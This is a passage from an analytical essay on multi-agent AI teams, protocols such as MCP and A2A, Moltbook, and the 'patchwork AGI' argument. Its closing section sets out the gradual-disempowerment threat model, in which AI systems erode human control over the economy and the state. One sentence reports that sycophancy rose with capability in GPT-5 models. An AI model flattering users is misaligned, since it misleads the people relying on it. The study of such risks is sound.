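| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |

On financial analysis, an orchestrator raised the success rate by 80.8% in relative terms. On PlanCraft, independent agents lowered it by 70%, and even the best kind of team lowered it by 39%. On web research and office tasks, decentralised teams did best, but gained only about three percentage points on each. Averaged over all six benchmarks and four kinds of team, the relative change was −0.3%.

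One PlanCraft task is to make a diorite wall from six blocks of diorite. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks into a two-by-three grid and crafts the wall. In a centralised team, one agent researches the recipe, another checks the inventory and a third does the crafting. The lookup is instantaneous and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent is necessary. The other two use up budget on messages that contain nothing new. Most PlanCraft tasks also have steps that depend on earlier ones, so agents can't usefully work on those steps at the same time.

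The finance questions resemble the report on Acme. A single agent tends to search the news, then the filings, then other sources, and runs out of budget before it gets far with any of them. A centralised team can give regulation and news to one agent, filings to another and the effects on operations to a third. None has to wait for the others, and the orchestrator combines their findings at the end. Independent agents also gained a lot here, which suggests that much of the benefit came from searching more widely. Coordination added a further eight points or so.

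The study also gives each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1 and proposes that teams help below about 0.40. But the score barely separates Finance Agent (0.407), where teams gained the most, from PlanCraft (0.419), where they lost the most. It is also partly circular, because the researchers calibrated it against how well teams had done. A better guide is whether the parts of a task depend on each other, though someone has to judge that before deciding to use a team.

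### The 45% rule

The study's best-known result is that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. The figure comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results. Leaving its other terms aside, the effect of adding agents is:

0.040 − 0.236 × single-agent baseline

The baseline is a single agent's success rate, measured in standardised units above or below average. The effect reaches zero at 0.17 units above average, which the paper converts to a success rate of about 45%.

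This threshold is less certain than it looks. The 0.040 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The 0.236 is significant if all 260 results are treated as independent (p = 0.004), but not after correcting for the fact that they come from only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). The paper still calls the effect its most robust finding, because another term, the baseline on its own, remains significant after the correction. But that term mainly shows that every arrangement scores higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher, and it doesn't show that teams lose their advantage on those tasks.

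The table also contains exceptions. Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent on Workbench, where the single agent already scored 62.9%, while teams with an orchestrator did worse than a single agent on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent scored only 34.4%. The rule correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, but all 16 used SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench, with 20 tasks each. With so few tasks, each success rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

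Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in the journal version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, where they describe the threshold as a practical selection rule and not a universal principle.

The full formula explains about 37% of the variance in results it was not fitted to. A simpler version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the study's measures of coordination add very little. One reason is that each arrangement has the same overhead and efficiency values on every benchmark, so they can't reflect the difference between a finance team and a crafting team.

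The paper also reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on token counts in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. The teams fail on only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents do. Independent teams, for example, fail on 63% of tasks on average, compared with 53% for single agents.

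### Whether the gains shrink as models improve

If a stronger model makes a team less useful for a given task, better models could gradually replace coordination. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* cites earlier work by Gao and colleagues that found this pattern. It also tested three newer models on the web-research benchmark:

| Model | One agent | Best of four teams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
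| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% |

All three models have the same score on the study's index of general ability, but the two that did worse alone gained much more from working in a team. The gain seems to depend on how well a model does the task alone, not on its general ability. Chance may explain part of the pattern. The benchmark has only 100 questions, so an unlucky single-agent run makes the gain look bigger, and so does choosing the best of four teams, because the best result may be partly luck.

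The formula picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations in the main study, but it did poorly for these three newer models. It recommended a hybrid team for all three, and centralised or decentralised teams did better each time. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the study can't show whether the same threshold applies to the much stronger models of 2026.

Even if it does, teams might still help. A model that succeeds on 80% of today's finance questions may succeed on only 30% of a harder set, such as reports that compare forty companies. Teams could then be useful for the new questions even if the old ones no longer required them. Results on the harder set would matter more for aggregate competence.

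### What a team costs

Comparisons between teams and single agents often give the team more computing power. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* cites a fifteenfold increase in token use from Anthropic's 2025 account of its multi-agent research system. A fair test would let the single agent use a similar amount of computing power, for instance by working longer or trying again. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes research that gave both the same amount and found that, with some important exceptions, most of the teams' apparent advantage came from extra computing.

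The scaling study was designed to avoid this problem, but its figures leave some doubt that it did. It reports a matched total of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. It also reports that single agents had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as centralised teams, although their average success rates were almost identical (46.6% and 46.3%). Both can be true only if the matched total leaves out many of the tokens that teams use, such as those in their messages. In that case, extra tokens explain part of the teams' gain on finance questions, and their losses on PlanCraft are more striking because they came despite the extra tokens.

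A more expensive team can still be worthwhile for a developer. If a correct financial report is worth $50, raising the success rate from 35% to 63% is worth paying $3 instead of $0.20. But a population with a fixed budget would complete fewer tasks overall if it made the same choice.

The best number of agents is also hard to establish. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. The number of tokens per agent fell until teams reached about eight agents, then rose. The total number of tokens rose throughout.

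This does not make eight the best size for a team, because the experiment measured tokens, not the quality of the applications. Suppose a project needs 64,000 tokens of shared planning, each agent uses 5,000 tokens for its own work, and communication takes 1,000 tokens times the square of the number of agents. One agent uses 70,000 tokens. Eight agents use 168,000, or 21,000 each, the lowest average for any team size. The average falls mainly because more agents share the planning, and it would fall even if eight agents produced no better an application than one.

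A second experiment by Wu and colleagues did measure quality, on five applications. A team with specialised roles and a central coordinator completed 85.7% of the required functions, compared with 82.0% for Claude Code working as a single agent. With only five applications, the difference could easily be due to chance. The two used similar numbers of tokens, but the team took about a third longer. The same design beat MetaGPT, an older multi-agent framework, by 84% to 51%, but used four times as many tokens.

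### Changing only the protocol

None of these experiments varies the shared standard through which agents communicate. *ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the infrastructure that connects agents. It changes only the protocol (A2A, ANP, Agora or IBM's ACP) and keeps the model, prompts, tasks and team structure the same.

| Test | ACP | A2A | ANP | Agora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
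| Document questions: tasks completed, on average | 5.25 | 9.29 | 7.28 | 6.27 |
| Document questions: quality out of 5 | 2.27 | 2.51 | 2.14 | 2.33 |
| 1,000 requests: average time per request | 9.66 s | 9.70 s | 11.36 s | 13.14 s |
| Repeated crashes: share of earlier answer discovery kept | 92% | 99% | 87% | 81% |

On the document questions, teams using the same model completed 77% more tasks with A2A than with ACP. Du and colleagues suggest that A2A's simple messages and Agent Cards suit a planner that hands out work in turns. But the quality scores differed much less, and ANP came second on completed tasks and last on quality. The paper's main text gives confidence intervals for the speed results but not for these, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference would recur in another run.

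The speed results are more reliable. The whole batch took 55 minutes with Agora, compared with 40 with ACP. Translating messages into and out of each protocol's format took at most 4 milliseconds per message with four workers, so it explains almost none of the difference. The other 3.5 seconds per request may come from how each implementation opens connections or handles waiting requests.

In the crash test, the researchers shut down three of eight agents every two minutes. With A2A, the agents still found answers almost as often as before. That rate was only about 15% of queries to begin with, and Du and colleagues describe it as a sign that messages still get through, not as a test of correct answers. ANP and a hardened version of Agora met all five security requirements, while A2A and ACP lacked two of them. A team that handles medical records might therefore choose ANP or the hardened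 Agora despite their slower messages.

Some of these differences may come from the software packages rather than the standards. Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of a Hop*, compared two implementations of A2A with the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), a standard from the industry body Ecma International. They timed a chain of agents that chooses relevant Reddit communities for a question and then searches them.

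| Average time | NLIP | A2A, standard package | A2A, alternative package |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simple hand-off | 8 ms | 66 ms | 32 ms |
| Whole chain | 778 ms | 859 ms | 781 ms |

Sinha and colleagues timed hand-offs using the A2A and NLIP protocols, but did not measure whether the answers were right. One A2A package took twice as long as the other for the same hand-off. Most of the time gap between A2A and NLIP came from opening connections, and reusing connections removed nearly all of the gap on the faster hardware. The protocol made little difference to the total time for the whole chain, because the language model took most of that time. Using NLIP instead of A2A for 100 simple hand-offs would save only about six seconds.

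ProtocolBench is the best available evidence that the choice of protocol can change how many tasks a team completes. It uses one model for every protocol, so it can't show whether protocols matter more than models. It also connects all the agents in advance, so, like similar tests of MCP, it can't measure the benefit of easier connection.

### Whether capable agents cooperate

A protocol can deliver a message, but the agent has to decide to send it. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work. Diyi Yang, the senior author, concludes that the main bottleneck is social intelligence rather than coding skill. Better infrastructure, such as a shared record of which agent is changing which file, might also help.

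*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tests cooperation in a much simpler setting, where agents lose nothing by helping one another and the instructions explicitly tell them to cooperate. Across eight widely used models, the more capable ones did not cooperate more. Explicit protocols for sharing information roughly doubled the performance of agents that lacked the skill to coordinate. Small rewards for sharing worked better when agents had the skill but withheld help.

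These protocols are more like office procedures than like A2A, because they specify what to share and when. They are evidence that rules for working together can make up for weaknesses in a model. But the right rules may differ between situations, and *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) argues that fixed communication protocols are too rigid for agents that meet in the open world. That criticism applies less to A2A, which lets agents decide what to write, but A2A therefore lacks the rules that helped the weaker models.

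### Copies that make the same mistake

Teams of agents can improve accuracy by comparing answers, but copies of one model may make the same mistake. The agent and its reviewer probably did so when counting days in Huyut's banking tests.

Suppose a model is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and three copies answer each one. Their errors might be independent, or all three might get the same fifth of the questions wrong and each get 87.5% of the rest right.

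| | Independent errors | A fifth of questions mislead every copy |
|---|---|---|
| One copy is right | 70% | 70% |
| The majority of three is right | 78% | 77% |
| The answer is right when all three agree | 93% | 73% |
| The majority of very many copies is right | almost 100% | 80% |

With three copies, shared errors hardly affect the majority vote, but they make agreement much less informative. A user who trusts unanimous answers would be wrong 27% of the time instead of 7%. Adding copies cannot raise accuracy above 80%. A developer who tests only small teams could easily miss this limit.

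The independent teams in the scaling study do not test voting, because their final step joins the answers without choosing between them. Its decentralised teams do compare answers, and those that mixed stronger and weaker models scored on average 2 percentage points higher than those built only from the stronger model. A team with two copies of GPT-5 and one of the smaller GPT-5 nano scored 56%, compared with 50% for a team of only GPT-5 copies. This 6-point difference could be due to chance, because the test had only 100 questions. The paper attributes most of the gains to the stronger model in each team.

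Centralised teams lost accuracy when they mixed models, but the mixed teams did better with the stronger model as worker and the weaker one as orchestrator than with the roles reversed. The difference was 2 to 5 percentage points and held for models from all three companies. This suggests that a strong worker can matter more than a strong orchestrator, at least on web research.

Shared standards make it easier to assemble a team from different companies' models, which could make the team members less likely to make the same errors. But the weaker members may lower the team's accuracy more than their independence raises it, and models from different companies can still make the same mistake if they learned from the same inaccurate web pages.

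### Millions of agents on Moltbook

The teams in these experiments had a task, a budget and a designer. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Matt Schlicht launched in late January 2026, connected far more agents without any of these. It works much like the discussion site Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote through a programming interface, and people can watch. By 3 March 2026, it had 2,852,409 registered agents and more than 12 million comments, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026).

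*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analyses over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. That is roughly 6.5% of the number registered in March, although the two counts probably cover different periods.

It is also unclear how much of the activity came from agents acting on their own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users taking part in interactions, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* acknowledges a debate about verifying agents and human presence on the site. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) explains that linking an account to a human operator is optional, so a reader often can't tell who is behind it. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), a study of who replies to whom, warns that the site's novelty and speed raise questions about the validity of such analyses.

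*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* finds that the activity shows many of the same statistical regularities as human communities, along with some distinctive patterns. But agents trained on human discussions could reproduce these regularities without working on anything together. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) examines more directly whether the posting is social, and concludes that either Moltbook is largely a thin imitation of human behaviour without sustained exchange, or any real social behaviour among the agents takes a very different form from human conversation.

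Establishing joint problem-solving would require a task that the connected agents completed and that the best of them could not have completed alone for the same cost. Counts of posts and replies cannot establish this. On this evidence, connecting a very large number of agents was not enough to produce joint problem-solving.

Moltbook was a poor setting for joint work, however. Most of its agents worked as personal assistants or coding agents and posted on the side. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* compares this to programmers who use the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow alongside their work. Programmers who ask questions there usually need the answer and can test it by running the code, but a Moltbook agent could gain approval from other agents without anybody checking whether its post was useful.

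A better test would give a random half of a large group of working agents access to such a network, then compare how many difficult tasks each half completes with the same models and budget. If the connected half did better, a further trial could add shared tasks, payments or checks one at a time to see which helped.

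## The argument that infrastructure matters more, premise by premise

Moltbook's agents had no task in common. A network could be more productive if each agent could do something the others couldn't, and they consulted and hired each other for those skills. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in such a network. They define AGI as the ability to perform any task that people routinely perform. Under this "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, the group would have that ability even though no single agent did.

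The paper's example is a financial analysis report. An orchestrator asks one agent to find news and filings, a second to extract the revenue and income figures, and a third to run code to find trends. The orchestrator then writes the summary. Agents can't work like this unless they can find and message each other, so the paper calls standards such as MCP and A2A a critical enabler. It adds that the spread of these standards "may be as significant a driver" of general ability as improvements in the agents' own skills.

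This appears to be the strongest published version of the argument, and at most it claims that infrastructure matters as much as skills. The paper offers no measurement of either. It is mainly about safety, and the sentence on standards is a passing judgement.

Calling standards an enabler also doesn't show how much they matter. In the ten-step chain, success falls to zero if every hand-off fails, but also if every step fails. To support the stronger claim that infrastructure matters more, researchers would need to test old models with new standards and new models with old ones. They would also have to show that the newer models could not have built the missing connections themselves.

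### Drexler's AI services

The underlying idea is older. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services instead of a single mind, which he called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). One of the services is developing new services, so the collection can keep extending to new tasks. Drexler (2019) summarized the idea in a set of slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*: "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI".

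Drexler pictures the services as tiles that cover a space of possible tasks. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap is a service that nobody has developed yet. The central problem is to match each task to the right service. One method is to represent tasks and services as lists of numbers, so that each task is close to the services that suit it, and then pick the nearest service.

Shared standards play a much smaller part in this account. New capabilities come from automated research and development, and developers can fix many of the matches in advance. Drexler also expected AI systems to use ordinary software through interfaces no worse than the existing ones, and he noted that automating the "glue code" that joins programs would make integration easier. His model therefore already contains a major objection to the claim about standards, namely that capable systems may be able to connect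 themselves.

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), an early reply to Drexler, calls the ideas important but questions many of the conclusions. In hindsight, Drexler's weakest assumption was probably that individual systems would stay narrow. When he wrote, recognising faces, classifying images and translating text took different networks, and he found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge. A single language model now translates, writes code and analyses accounts.

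The argument from specialised agents to the importance of standards has five premises:

1. Agents' skills are uneven and complementary.
2. Specialists are cheaper than one general model.
3. Coordination cost is what keeps specialists from combining.
4. Standards lower that cost.
5. Routing each task to the right agent yields general ability.

### 1. Agents' skills are uneven and complementary

Tomašev and colleagues describe current models as patchy, because a model may reason at PhD level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. They also cite time horizons below three hours for most models on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

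That figure is out of date. METR, the research organisation that developed the measure, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If one agent can do two days' worth of a person's work, there is less reason to divide the work among several.

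But a longer horizon doesn't mean a model is equally good at everything. *Can LLMs Test Terminal User Interfaces?* (2026) gave four recent models ten minutes at a time to look for faults in text-based programs, and no model led on every measure. Gemini 3.5 Flash found 27 unique faults, Claude Opus 4.8 found 24, GPT-5.5 found 18 and DeepSeek V4 Pro found 16. Opus was the most expensive of the four, but its tests never reached the most code.

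The agents in the financial example differ mostly in their tools. One can search, another can parse documents and a third can run code. A developer could remove these differences by connecting all three tools to one agent, perhaps through MCP, and would then not need a team. Other differences would remain no matter how good the models became. Only a bank can authorise a replacement for a lost card, and only a publisher can sell access to its archive. The premise is therefore more secure when agents differ in what they are allowed to see or do than when they differ in skill.

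One advantage the paper lists for AI teams is that the agents can be copies of a single model, which makes them less likely to work at cross purposes. But copies have the same weaknesses, so they can have the complementary skills that the hypothesis needs only where their tools or harnesses differ.

### 2. Specialists are cheaper than one general model

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, a specialist model might still cost slightly less.

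If a specialist is only slightly cheaper than a general model, the saving leaves little to spend on coordination. Suppose a debt analysis costs 50 cents from a general model and 10 cents from an equally good specialist. The specialist is worth using if finding it, connecting to it and checking its work cost less than 40 cents. If the general model's price falls to 12 cents, those costs have to stay below 2 cents.

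There is good evidence that cheaper models can be good enough. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) tested agents on 729 tasks in business software. Working through a terminal, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.5% of them at an average cost of 9 cents, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 78.7% at $1.22. But both are general models, and a company can switch between such models inside its own product without a registry or an agreement with anyone else's agent, so this kind of saving doesn't depend much on shared infrastructure.

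Some of Drexler's evidence for specialisation has the same limitation. He describes a translation system with thousands of small networks, in which a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The networks all started with the same design and specialised during training. The division of labour was efficient, but it took place inside a single model and required no protocol between agents.

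The premise still holds for specialists whose advantage is hard to copy, for example because they learned from private records. It also holds for very frequent tasks, where saving a cent each time adds up.

### 3. Coordination cost keeps them from combining

If the difficulty of coordination were the main obstacle, agents should do much better together once somebody has connected them. Researchers at Google and MIT connected the agents in advance in their scaling study, but on average the teams did no better than single agents. The teams did much worse on Minecraft crafting, which shows that connecting agents is sometimes not worthwhile even when it takes no effort.

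Premise 3 is more plausible if coordination cost includes agreeing on what a request means and checking the result. Teams can fail at both even when every message arrives. But this broad definition makes premise 4 harder to support, because MCP and A2A mainly make connecting easier, which is only one part of coordination. If coordination cost covers only connecting, premise 4 is plausible but premise 3 often fails.

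Companies can also connect their agents without the new standards. In The Information's *Panel Recap*, Zhang of Decagon, which makes customer-support agents, describes projects in which several agents replace a lost credit card or dispute a charge. Most of these projects were still pilots, and the agents mostly coordinated through traditional APIs. The companies could already exchange messages, so something else was probably holding many of the projects back, perhaps liability for a wrongly cancelled card.

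### 4. Standards lower that cost

The example of 500 connectors and 60 adapters supports this premise, but it assumes that a person has to write every connector. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) states the opposing view in its title. A walled garden is a platform that makes it hard for outside software to use its data or services. A capable agent can read documentation, operate a website through a browser or write its own connector, so ability can sometimes substitute for standards.

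Bechard and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow compared three ways for an agent to use business software. The first agent had a ready-made MCP server for each platform. The second operated each platform's website through a browser. The third had a terminal, where it could write code that called each platform's API directly. None of the agents had the documentation in this comparison.

| Model | MCP server for the platform | Browser | Terminal |
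|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% ($0.51 per task) | 72.2% ($3.29) | 72.7% ($0.56) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% ($0.58) | 79.9% ($3.97) | 78.7% ($1.22) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8% ($0.23) | 73.4% ($0.43) | 73.5% ($0.19) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% ($0.11) | 68.9% ($0.69) | 77.5% ($0.09) |

The terminal agents succeeded about twice as often as the agents with platform-specific MCP servers. One task was to order an iPad Pro. The MCP agent found it in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it opened a support ticket. The terminal agent sent badly formed requests and tried addresses that didn't exist, but it recovered from both mistakes and placed the order.

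Bechard and colleagues blame the narrow sets of tools on these servers, not MCP itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 11.5% of the time on ServiceNow, with 83 tools, and 55.6% of the time on the business-management platform ERPNext, with only seven general-purpose tools. The browser agents also controlled their browser through an MCP server, so the table's first two columns compare two kinds of MCP tools.

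The results also show how much the choice of interface can matter. For any one model, the best interface beat the worst by 35 to 41 percentage points, while for any one interface, the best model beat the worst by at most 11. As with variance shares, these gaps would change with a different set of models. The best interface was often the platform's ordinary API, which nobody had built specially for agents.

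Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, tested a narrower job on GitHub. The agent had to find an issue, create a branch, apply and commit a patch, propose the change for merging, and count some files. Some runs used GitHub's official MCP server, with 44 tools, and others used GitHub's command-line program, `gh`. Two of the seven harnesses don't support MCP, and both completed all four of their runs in the main test. Even a model with 27 billion parameters, run on the researchers' own hardware, could do the job without MCP. For a well-defined job with familiar tools, an agent may not need to be especially capable to manage without it.

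It is less clear which interface is cheaper. In 13 comparisons that used the same harness and model with both interfaces, MCP runs used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as command-line runs, with a median of 0.93. Three of 19 runs failed with each interface. Alier Forment and colleagues call the cost comparison inconclusive. Their finding is a useful correction to a widely cited estimate that MCP uses 35 times as many tokens.

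Both experiments replaced MCP with infrastructure that already existed. GitHub's API and `gh` are available to any competitor's agent, and training data probably includes many examples of both. The experiments therefore show that agents can often do without a new standard where good older ones exist, but they didn't test whether agents can do without standards altogether. Even a capable agent also needs permission to use a tool. In the MCP runs, the researchers removed GitHub credentials from the agent's command line, so any attempt to fall back on `gh` would fail.

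Without a suitable API, an agent may have to use a website designed for people. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, gave agents 91 shopping tasks in four simulated online shops and averaged the results across four models from 2025. The F1 score combines how many of the right products an agent found with how few wrong ones it included. A perfect score is 1.

| How the agent used the shops | F1 score | Tokens per task | Time per task |
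|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | 0.67 | 241,000 | 291 s |
| A search engine that had copied the pages | 0.77 | 47,000 | 50 s |
| MCP, with a different format for each shop | 0.75 | 140,000 | 62 s |
| NLWeb, with one format for all shops | 0.76 | 71,000 | 53 s |

NLWeb adds a standard way to ask questions in ordinary language and returns results in a shared vocabulary. Compared with plain MCP, it barely changed the F1 score but used about half as many tokens. The models could evidently handle each shop's format, so the common format mostly reduced token use.

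The benefit of structured access also depended on the request. When customers named a specific product or precise features, every model did better with any of the last three methods than the best model did with web pages. For vague requests, such as a keyboard for remote work, web pages scored 0.63 and MCP 0.59. With MCP, GPT-4.1 found exactly the right set of products in 11% of the vague searches, while GPT-5 did substantially better.

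The way an interface presents actions can affect a model's performance even when the available actions are identical. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) compared the same actions presented as MCP tools and as text commands. On household tasks in a text-based simulation, Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with MCP and 56.7 with commands. On a shopping test, it scored 64.4 with MCP and 59.5 with commands. The better format also depended on the model. Most of the models tested were small or older, and stronger ones may be less sensitive to the format.

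Standards can still save money when agents are able to connect to services on their own. Suppose an agent spends 20 cents working out an interface each time it uses a service, and an MCP server costs $2,000 to write and maintain. The server pays for itself after 10,000 uses. Agents can reduce the repeated cost by saving what they have worked out. *I-PTC* (2026) tested agents that write code in a session where earlier variables and functions remain available. With most models, these agents reached the best or nearly the best accuracy while using fewer tokens. An agent could also publish a working connector for others, but that would add to the shared infrastructure, not replace it.

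Infrastructure has a poor record of making up for weak agents. KQML and FIPA provided detailed standards for the weak agents of the 1990s, but little commercial use followed.

### 5. Routing yields general ability

A network of specialists needs an orchestrator to work out what each task requires, choose an agent and detect wrong answers. If this work takes general ability, the network is general only because its orchestrator already is.

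Suppose each of ten specialists succeeds on 95% of tasks in its own field and 10% of other tasks, while a general model succeeds on 80% of all tasks. The specialists do better only if the router picks the right one more than about 82% of the time. If a fifth of tasks fall outside every specialist's field, the specialists succeed on only 78% of tasks even with a perfect router.

Routing may not require the strongest model. When the scaling study tested mixed teams on web research, a weaker orchestrator with stronger workers did better than the reverse. Gaps between specialists are harder to deal with. In Drexler's model, a service that develops new services fills these gaps, though with a delay. But that service has to handle tasks that no existing agent can do, so much of the difficulty of general intelligence moves into it.

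Tomašev and colleagues allow for several routes to patchwork AGI. It might develop gradually, or suddenly if somebody introduces a smarter orchestrator. Agents might also borrow or buy each other's skills without a central orchestrator. People could even do some narrow or physical tasks, although the paper counts such a network as patchwork AGI only in a weaker sense. The sudden route fits poorly with the claim about standards, because the decisive improvement would be in the orchestrator's model or harness, and the protocols could stay the same.

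They suggest recognising patchwork AGI by whether a network routinely solves tasks that none of its agents can solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields. The team experiments so far fall far short of this. The largest gains in the scaling study were on financial questions alone, and its main comparisons used one model per team. Those gains therefore probably came from dividing up the search, not from complementary skills.

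Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, also argues that better models will not be enough. In his view, language models supply a necessary store of patterns, but the main obstacle to AGI is the lack of a layer that controls how a system uses them. This layer would have four levels:

- supplying context that brings out the relevant patterns
- checking whether the reasoning supports the answer
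- recording earlier conclusions so that the system can reverse mistakes
- coordinating several agents and deciding when to revise or withhold an answer

For the first level, Chang gives each possible rule a score:

S = ρ − d − γ log k

Here ρ is how strongly the context supports the rule, d is how poorly the rule fits the model's learned patterns, k is the number of examples, and γ sets the penalty for adding more examples. The model follows the rule with the highest score. In one experiment, after seeing the examples 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7, every leading model he tested treated the minus sign as a plus and gave 11 as the answer to 8 − 3.

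The experiment shows that a little context can sharply change a model's behaviour, but the model also needs the ability to infer the new rule. Some faults grow as models improve, which is better evidence for Chang's position. He reports that excessive agreement with users rose with capability across the GPT-5 series, reaching 11.4% with GPT-5.1. A larger model would not necessarily fix such a fault.

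Most of Chang's coordination layer, however, would be private software around a model, so his argument is mainly about the harness rather than protocols like MCP or A2A. Only the fourth level comes close to connecting separate agents, and it doesn't require companies to share a standard.

### The adoption argument

Tomašev and colleagues add that the timing of patchwork AGI depends on economics as well as technical feasibility. They cite the productivity J-curve, which economists associate with technologies such as electricity and computing. Companies first spend time and money reorganising, which lowers their measured productivity, and the larger gains come later.

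Suppose 100 employees process 1,000 insurance claims a week, or ten each. While 20 of them redesign the work around agents, the other 80 process 800 claims, so average output across all 100 falls to eight. After the change, the same 100 employees process 1,500 claims, or 15 each. The company looks less productive during the redesign, although it is investing in a better system.

The paper describes two cases. If agents remain expensive to use, the network stays sparse and general ability arrives later. If standards reduce the cost of integration to nearly zero, "hyper-adoption" could follow, and the network could rapidly become more complex.

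The J-curve is partly a reason to doubt the second case. In the insurance example, the company also has to retrain staff and decide who approves a claim and who is responsible for errors. MCP could make the connection almost free without reducing most of this work. The Information gives an example of what reorganisation can achieve inside one company. Pandey of Cisco says that agents cut certain engineering tasks from 49 days to 16 minutes and that the company has automated 30% of its tasks. Those are Cisco's own figures, and the account doesn't separate the effect of the agents from that of changes to the process.

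The argument also assumes that a more densely connected network is more intelligent. Moltbook and the earlier formula, in which twenty agents that all communicated with each other worked no faster than one, are both evidence against this. Extra connections help only if agents use them for work that is worth the time.

However, rapid adoption could happen without new standards. If models become good enough to connect themselves to ordinary websites and APIs, integration costs could fall sharply whether or not companies adopt A2A. The prediction of hyper-adoption could therefore be right even if the paper is wrong about how much standards contribute.

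### Which premises hold for which tasks

| Kind of task | Premises with good support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Work that needs another party's data or permission, such as replacing a bank card | 1, 3 and 4 | Connection standards don't settle who is liable for errors |
| Frequent, simple tasks with an automatic check, such as sorting invoices | 2 and 5 | One company can do the routing internally |
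| Work on services with good APIs or familiar command-line programs | 4, but only for saving money | A capable agent can connect itself |
| Broad research with separate parts, such as comparing forty companies | 4, if the sources are hard to reach | Copies of one model can divide the work |
| Work whose steps depend on each other, such as crafting in Minecraft | None consistently | Hand-offs can cost more than they add |
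| New tasks outside every specialist's field | 1 | Something must first develop the missing skill |

The full argument needs all five premises to hold for the same tasks, and none of these groups of tasks clearly meets that condition. Work that depends on other parties' data or permission comes closest. The second premise matters less there, because an agent may have no alternative supplier, and better models would not remove the need for access. But an agent can do such work, for example replacing a customer's bank card, without adding much to general ability. It is therefore most plausible that standards matter as much as skills for tasks that depend on access, and much less plausible for general problem-solving.

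## What this means for judging risk from many AI systems

AI systems could weaken human control even if none of them tries to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace them in each.

People steer these institutions deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people have a less visible but more important influence because the institutions need them to do the work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70%. If companies replace most workers with AI, households will have less to spend, and the economy will respond less to what people want.

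States also depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. "Rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, have less need to listen to their citizens, and a state that lives on taxes from AI companies might behave similarly. An automated police force would have no officers who could refuse an order. Communities that adopted very harmful ideas have tended to fail, which limited how far those ideas spread. That limit would weaken if AI systems could spread ideas without people.

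Repairing one institution can weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs, they keep an income but rely on a state that no longer depends on them. They might still be richer than today while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

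### The competence this would take

The scenario assumes "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions". Kulveit and colleagues think incremental improvements could produce these alternatives without a sudden jump in ability. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technical progress. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk from many agents and lists the competence involved as "variable".

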